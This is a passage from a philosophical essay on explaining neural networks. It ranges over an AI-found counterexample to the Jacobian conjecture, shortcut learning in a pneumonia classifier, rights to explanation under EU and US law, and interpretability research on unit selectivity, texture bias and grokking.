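The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an extremely quick verification. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed both steps with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. They also obtained counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding extra numbers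 that the map leaves unchanged.

None of this depends on any fact about Fable, so the two steps would be just as convincing if the map had come from any other source. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen say in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They could explain which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

Mathematicians soon explained why the counterexample works. In Tao's account, the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as such a product in three ways, because any of its factors can be the linear one, so the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair it came from. But if the linear factor was t − 1 and the cubic changes very slightly, the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. One can therefore undo the multiplication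 locally but not globally. Tao still lacks a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, in which a complicated set of pairs turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. His account doesn't explain how Fable arrived at the map, and refuting the conjecture required neither that explanation nor his.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains why this is possible using an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they support it. Duede argues that a network's opacity is a problem chiefly when people treat its outputs as findings in their own right, and that it does no harm when the outputs only suggest what to investigate.

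Duede's main example comes from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic quantity, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the signature was probably related to the geometric quantities. The researchers used the network's gradients to identify three of these quantities, from which mathematicians formulated a conjecture. They found counterexamples, refined the conjecture, and proved the refined version. One might object that the gradients were themselves a kind of explanation of the network. Duede replies that a search through combinations of inputs would have found the same three quantities, and that the proof relies on neither the gradients nor such a search.

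It is harder to say what justifies a result that no person can check. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey say that if a neural network that had never made a mistake on such cases approved all 1,834, mathematicians would have strong inductive support for the theorem but no proof, because nobody would know what reasoning the network had carried out. If a model instead writes out a full formal proof, a simple program can check each step. The result can then count as mathematical knowledge, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and nobody knows how the model found it.

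In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to this way of thinking about Appel and Haken's proof. He held that anyone who accepts a computer's result relies on the empirical claim that carefully written programs are reliable. Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning can use it without first testing her memory. The dispute affects what kind of knowledge the theorem is, but on either view people can rely on the checking program without understanding the network that found the proof.

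The check justifies the claim that the conjecture is false. It doesn't show that people should trust Fable's next claim, and if Alpöge had posted the map without testing it, he would have been right by luck. Most decisions have no comparable check. When the hospital's network flags a scan, a radiologist reads it, so in Duede's terms the flag is only a suggestion about where to look. But nobody checks the order in which the scans are read. A patient whose scan the network doesn't flag waits longer, and that delay also needs a justification.

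### A network that recognised the hospital

Explaining why a network scores well can also weaken the case for using it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

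A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each original source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The reason seems to be that 34% of the Mount Sinai scans were labelled as pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH scans. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia scans therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we pick one pneumonia scan and one other scan and rank them by hospital alone, the pneumonia scan ranks higher about 73% of the time, and another 25% are ties. Counting a tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked the real test scans this way, without using the images, they got 0.861.

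Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. This shows that information about the hospital was available in the scans, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

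A second experiment gives better evidence of use. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each source.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
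| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a scan's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on scans from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they tended to do on scans from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using signs of which hospital a scan came from.

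This explains a pattern in the scores rather than any one patient's score. The network's use of the hospital can also be defended, because if pneumonia is much more common at one hospital, the hospital is evidence about the patient, and doctors use such background rates too. But a sign that is on all her patients' scans can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of them have pneumonia. In Indiana, with a threshold low enough to catch 38 of the 39 cases, the network flagged about 2,900 of the 3,807 scans.

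A cue can be misleading even if it works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors use tubes. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think a medical algorithm needs no justification beyond a tested record. Alex John London argued for this in 2019 by comparing algorithms to drugs. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) recounts his point that clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories over evidence from trials. London concludes that doctors should judge algorithms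 by their results too.

Buijsman objects that we should compare a diagnostic network with a doctor, not with a drug, because it replaces part of the doctor's judgement. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain that she prescribes it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. This is a good point, but it doesn't refute London's argument, because the hospital can give a similar reason for following its network, which is that the network has usually been right about similar patients. Buijsman himself leaves open whether we trust doctors for their reasons or for their record.

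The reasons people give for a decision don't always show what caused it, either. Buckner mentions psychological research suggesting that people infer the explanations they give for their own behaviour, and do so less reliably than we might suppose. But a doctor's reasons can be useful even if they didn't cause her diagnosis. If she points to fluid at the base of the left lung, a colleague can check the scan for it.

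Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave London's conclusion a more general basis in 2021. They rely on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. Durán had already applied this idea to computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (2019) treats opacity as a limit on people's access to a justification, since nobody can survey all the computational steps. On this view, a result can be justified even if people can't follow how the computer produced it.

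Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem of trust. If a heatmap is supposed to show how a network works, somebody has to show that it is right, which seems to require another tool, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that some tools don't need this further support. A counterfactual explanation is only the claim that a certain change to the input would reverse the output, and anyone can test that by running the network again.

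The most serious difficulty for reliabilism is saying which process has to be reliable, which epistemologists call the generality problem. Suppose the network from Zech and colleagues flags a patient at Mount Sinai. We can correctly describe the process that produced the flag as "using this network on scans from both hospitals", which has an AUC of 0.931, or as "using this network on scans from Mount Sinai", which has an AUC of 0.805.

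A reliabilist can answer that we should use the narrowest group for which there is enough data, and test the network again at each new hospital. Zech and colleagues recommend such tests, which require no explanation of the network. But someone still has to think of the right groups. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its ward scans every time, and Zech and colleagues learned why only when they looked through the images. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and the system stored their images with the colours inverted. A record of past success is therefore a good justification when new cases resemble the old ones in the features the network relies on, but it is hard to know whether they do without some idea of what those features are.

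### What the person affected is owed

Someone who loses a job or a benefit may accept that the system is usually right and still want to know why it decided against her. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that she is entitled to an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Washington, D.C., which used a complicated model to rate its teachers and fired some of them based on their ratings. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

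Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who can't avoid a powerful institution need to have a say in its rules, plan their lives around them, and contest mistakes. She distinguishes three kinds of explanation that might help. An intentional explanation gives the reasons somebody acted on, and a causal one gives the causes, which need not be reasons. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of a decision, so it is a justification.

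Her proposal combines the last two. Institutions would have to tell people the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and what people generally need to do to get a good result. They would also have to provide free experts to help. They usually wouldn't have to reconstruct how a particular decision was made. For example, the Australian government used a program that estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Somebody who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing anything more about their own cases.

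Vredenburgh thinks evidence without reasons is often not enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known to do so, because they can't tell from a bare score why the employer thinks it matters.

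Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right, because explanations are either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think this happens too rarely to support something as weighty as a right. The Australian case partly supports each side. Auditors could have found the fault in the formula without explaining it to claimants, but when they miss such a fault, the people affected need to know the formula to defend themselves.

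A different objection is that there may be no reasons to give. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation the moral case calls for may be impossible to extract from automated systems. Vredenburgh can partly answer this, because the people who adopted the system can give normative reasons. A government can explain why it averages income, or admit that it has no good reason.

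Justifying a decision is harder when it comes from a deep network, because the network's owners may not know what rule it follows. Vredenburgh suggests explaining such a network through a simpler model with similar outputs, but similar outputs can have different causes. She would forbid a procedure that distributes serious harms or withholds things to which people are entitled if the people affected have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. A defender of a very accurate network may think this too strict.

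### Decisions rather than algorithms

Scott Robbins, whose argument Buijsman also discusses, thinks the demand for explanation applies to decisions, not algorithms, and depends on how much a decision affects other people. For example, people have to explain hitting someone but not craving Chinese food. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's moves need no explanation, because a bad move harms nobody. The hospital's network would need less support if the hospital used it only to put the pile in order than if it used it to send people home.

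Robbins then argues that explainable AI defeats its own purpose. To judge an explanation, people have to know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he says, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

Buijsman shows that this second argument fails. People can judge whether somebody drives well without being able to write down the rules of good driving, and engineers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write. Likewise, a radiologist knows that a technician's letter isn't a sign of pneumonia, although she couldn't write a program that recognises pneumonia. The first argument doesn't depend on the second and is much more plausible. Its weakness is that small effects can add up. A short delay may be trivial for one patient, but it matters if the network delays the same kind of patient every time.

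### What the law asks for

European and American law mostly follow Robbins's first point and attach duties to decisions. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) argues that this amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and should at least enable people to use their other rights, including the rights to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, an article from a society for technology lawyers, notes that a company can't tell people which criteria it relied on unless it knows them. To that extent, the law prevents companies from using a complete black box for these decisions.

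The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually determined the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but a contrast showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Because the explanation must cover what actually determined the result, it has to be causal and faithful. The company doesn't have to show that its credit check was fair, although the customer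 can use the explanation to dispute it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system, in areas such as hiring and credit. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. This is again mostly a causal question, but it covers the whole procedure, including what people did with the system's output. The article was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties but applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until those duties apply.

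In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to give specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can therefore be a sufficient answer, because the lender has to disclose what caused the refusal but doesn't have to show that it was a good reason to refuse a loan. Other parts of the law limit which factors lenders may use, for instance by forbidding discrimination by race or sex.

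Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that lawmakers should care more about justification than about explanation. US employment law comes closer to this. As Vredenburgh describes it, the law relies on statistical patterns because discrimination is hard to detect in a single case. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply but only 38 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 76% of the men's. That is below the 80% that regulators use as a rule of thumb, and the employer may have to justify its hiring method. In 2025 the federal government told its agencies to give such cases less priority, but the statute still allows rejected applicants to sue. They can win without an explanation of why the employer turned down a particular applicant.

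## Cases where one question is answered and another is not

If researchers could explain a network's accuracy but couldn't tell what its units represent, that would be only weak evidence that the explanation doesn't entail what the units represent, because people often overlook what follows from things they already know. Stronger evidence would be two networks for which one question has the same answer and the other has different answers. For example, if two networks are equally accurate for the same reason but their units represent different things, nobody could work out what the units represent from the reason for the accuracy alone. Cases where people inferred one answer from another and an experiment proved them wrong also help. Such cases show that one answer doesn't entail another, though it may still be good evidence for it.

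### Batterman and Woodward's reasons

Batterman and Woodward think it is far from obvious that explainable AI, if it succeeds, will automatically reveal why deep networks work so well, though they suspect that some philosophers expect it to. They give two reasons. First, the two kinds of explanation use different variables. Researchers in explainable AI look for fairly large-scale factors that people can recognise, such as a region of a scan, while the best explanation of success may involve correlations among many pixels that match no such factor. Second, the explanations differ in generality. An explanation of success concerns what deep networks have in common, whereas explainable AI typically concerns why one trained network made one classification rather than another.

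The first reason depends on an empirical question that Batterman and Woodward leave open. The second reason holds either way. Even a correct explanation of every output of the hospital's network would cover only that network, and wouldn't explain why a fully connected network did worse after training on the same scans. Conversely, Batterman and Woodward hold that there may be an explanation of why a network works even if people can't interpret its decisions.

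### Useful patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make a network get it wrong. Many researchers regarded such errors as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that the alterations change patterns that people can't see but that do help to classify images.

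Their definitions make this precise. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f be any function that turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

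For example, suppose cats average 0.5 on some feature and dogs average −0.5. If the adversary can shift the feature by at most 0.2, the average for cats stays at or above 0.3, so the feature is robust. If the adversary can shift it by 0.8, the average for cats can fall to −0.3, and the feature then indicates the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network would put it in a new class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, the network might classify an altered photograph as "cat", and it would be labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog. To a person, the whole dataset seems mislabelled. They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. With new classes picked at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared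 with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information can leak into the random labels, but another version of the experiment makes it hard to explain the result by this leak. In that version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned what the dogs in these pictures look like would call ordinary dogs cats, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed wrong labels.

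Networks can therefore succeed partly because of patterns that nobody can name. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that explanations of such networks' decisions can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. That seems right for a complete explanation of an output but too strong for a partial one. For example, erasing a technician's letter from an image may cancel the network's flag, which would show that the letter contributed to the flag even if the network also relied on patterns people can't see.

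Later work has questioned how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them respond to small patterns entangled with recognisable ones, so they may be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They built versions of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them using four methods. Three of these, including one in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image, use no labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. With robust features, the classifier reached at least 79% of the accuracy it had with the original images, whichever training method they used. With non-robust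 features, this fell to 31% for the worst method. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This limits what Ilyas and colleagues found, but some of the accuracy of a network trained with labels can still come from such shortcuts.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't use these features and seem to exploit blind spots in one set of weights instead. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. The distinction matters for a theory of adversarial examples, but the argument here depends only on there being some useful features that people can't interpret.

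These features also raise a question about justification. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use them in their own categories if they could recognise them. High accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a radiologist could learn to spot the technician's letter and still refuse to count it as a sign of pneumonia.

### Units with clear labels

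The opposite case is a unit that is easy to label but contributes little to a network's accuracy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked for such units using a measure of class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and most people would call it a cat unit.

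Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's test loss rose. If the network relied mainly on units with clear labels, removing those units should have raised the loss most. In a small fully connected network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

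However, removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts fairly well how much removing the unit reduces accuracy on the worst-affected class. Knowing that a unit responds to beds therefore helps explain why the network recognises bedrooms, but hardly helps explain its overall accuracy.

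Removing units one at a time from a trained network can also hide the contribution of redundant units, and the network learned its weights while the removed unit was present. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when Rana Ali Amjad and others removed many units together.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

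loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. With α at −1, the average selectivity of a convolutional network trained on small ImageNet pictures fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to about its normal level when selectivity reached 0.12, and got worse below 0.10. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

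Selectivity could have moved from single units to directions that combine several units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers. So two networks with the same architecture and data can be about equally accurate even if one has many units with clear class labels and the other has few, and one can't infer from a network's accuracy that its units have such labels. The result may not extend to other kinds of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing others.

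Even a well-supported label can leave much of a unit's meaning unexplained. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity …*, found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in a wide range of trained networks, using the same pictures neuroscientists use to find such regions in the brain. They then compared responses to 515 natural photographs. In the fusiform face area, responses from different people had a median correlation of 0.98 after noise correction. The face units of even the best network fell 0.32 short of the human level, partly because they exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. The label "face unit" can describe very different behaviour, because a unit passes the usual test whether it responds only to faces or just slightly more to faces than to anything else.

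Dipani and Ratan Murty also used the networks' units to predict brain activity. Leaving out the selective units made little difference, and using only those units made the predictions much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this study alongside one by Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance for a task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty tested how well units predict brain responses, not how much they contribute to a network's own accuracy, so their study doesn't confirm Morcos and colleagues' result.

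### The story about shapes

Many accounts of why convolutional networks succeed assume that their layers combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. Pictures that strongly activate late units do often show parts of objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this assumption the shape hypothesis and tested it with images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

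People and four networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The networks had correctly classified all the original objects and textures, so they weren't simply unable to recognise the objects.

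BagNets, introduced by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge in 2019, test more directly whether success requires large shapes. They are versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit can respond only to a small patch of the image, so the network can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and, separately, on copies that a program had repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The repainting keeps the shapes but makes the texture useless as a clue. The table gives the share of images for which the right class, out of 1,000, was among the network's top five guesses.

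| Largest patch | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A patch of 9 by 9 pixels is far too small to show the outline of a car, but patches of that size are enough for 70% accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can do fairly well without composing whole shapes. This doesn't prove that the ordinary ResNet-50 works the same way, and the last 20 points or so of accuracy may well depend on larger structures.

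The architecture doesn't determine which cues a network uses, either. After training on the repainted photographs, the same ResNet-50 design classified 81% of the conflicting images by shape, up from 22%. Someone who knew only that it was a deep convolutional network with good accuracy couldn't have told whether it relied mainly on shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force networks to choose between conflicting cues. They instead removed shape, texture and colour from images to varying degrees and measured how much the networks' performance fell. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, although newer architectures and training methods can greatly reduce this reliance. The results also differed by field, with colour mattering more in medical imaging and texture in satellite and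 aerial images. If Burgert and colleagues are right, "biased towards texture" is the wrong description, but the original explanation of the networks' success is still in doubt, because local shape isn't the whole outline of a car. Both groups accept that the networks classify photographs accurately but disagree about what the networks respond to.

### From one decision to the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explanations of single decisions don't reveal how a trained network works as a whole. They describe most of explainable AI as divide and conquer, in which researchers develop a separate method for each kind of user and situation. Such a method can identify what influenced one output or what would have changed it. They accept that this is sometimes enough, for instance to tell a loan applicant what to change, but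 they doubt that people can use such explanations to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A map of influential pixels would highlight the label, which would correctly explain this output but not why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and others examined CLIP's internals and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes possible to predict. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the problem in advance.

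Researchers could learn something general from many single explanations. For example, a hospital might explain a thousand flags and find that the technician's letter made the difference in 900 of them. However, Kästner and Crook argue that the results of separate methods tend to remain unconnected unless researchers plan a systematic investigation. They also distinguish holistic explanation, which they want, from the "global" methods already in use. A graph of how one input affects the output on average describes the whole model in a sense, but it doesn't show how the model's parts work together.

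Some researchers take their model of a better approach from Chris Olah's team, which studied the first five convolutional layers of an image classifier called InceptionV1. The team found a group of units that detect curves, using about 50,000 weights. Early units detect short edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To check that the units weren't just recognising certain curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves of various colours. The team also built a curve detector by setting every weight by hand according to their theory, and it responded very much like the original.

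This is unusually strong evidence about what part of a network does, though it explains almost nothing about why the network succeeds. The hand-built version shows that these weights are enough to detect curves, but not how much curve detection contributes to classifying photographs, or why training found weights that work on new photographs. Kästner and Crook hope such work will eventually explain whole systems, but admit that it takes far more time and labour than existing methods.

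### Do language models differ?

Most of these experiments used older image classifiers. Their numerical results may not hold for newer models, and Burgert and colleagues' findings suggest that some don't. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a successful network's representations always have a particular kind of meaning, but someone could still hold that, in large language models, answering one of the questions also answers the others.

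Jelassi and colleagues' proof that a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long random texts explains a difference between architectures without assuming anything about what the state represents. Conversely, Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and others in which language models encoded grammatical properties that they didn't need for their task. Researchers could decode those properties correctly and still learn nothing about why the models did well. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, which explains that one answer but not how often the model gets other sums right or why training led it to this method.

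Some findings suggest a closer connection. Hu and colleagues also cite 2024 studies by Curt Tigges, Jack Merullo and others, which found that language models used relatively consistent algorithms across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried them out. If this were generally true, one might infer a model's algorithm from its success at a task, though not the role of any particular unit. Sun and Toneva's comparison is evidence against this, since GPT-2 and Pythia models can do the same task even when their internals match poorly. However, the test could miss an algorithm that the two families share but store differently.

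## How an answer to one question can help with another

Sometimes an answer to one question also partly answers another. The best examples come from networks so small that researchers have worked out most of what they compute. For one such network, a single account of the mechanism explains what the internal parts represent, why the network gives each answer, and why it suddenly began to get new examples right.

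### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Engineers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

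The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a clock with P hours, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Here w = 2πk/P, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The middle of the network combines the points for a and b:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The final weights then give every possible answer c the score

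cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

On a clock of seven hours, 5 + 4 is 2. With k = 1, the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The first two formulas combine these into (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. Adding the scores for k = 2 brings the total for 2 to 2.00 and its neighbours' totals to 0.40, so the lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 hours, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, which may be why the network uses five.

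Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's scores. The loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. The network therefore uses the information about a + b that these directions carry.

Once they knew the five frequencies, they could follow how the algorithm developed during training. They measured how well the network did on its training pairs without those frequencies, and how well it did with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes it was memorising, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually built the trigonometric algorithm, though its loss on new pairs hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers was still interfering with the general algorithm. Training also used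 weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

This explains why a network generalised after first memorising, which is part of the success question, and the measurements required knowing what the internal directions stood for. The training procedure is also part of the explanation, since the networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regulariser. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come. The algorithm also doesn't explain why one architecture beats another, because *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network.

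One can't infer the mechanism from the success, either. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that also reach 100% accuracy but add in a different way, which Ziqian Zhong and others had discovered in 2023. These networks average the two points on the circle. The average points in the right direction, but it lies close to the centre if the two points are nearly opposite. On the seven-hour clock, averaging multiplies all the scores by 0.90 for 5 + 4 and by only 0.22 for 5 + 1. Yip and colleagues found that the networks compensate with additional frequencies, twice as high as the main ones.

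### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

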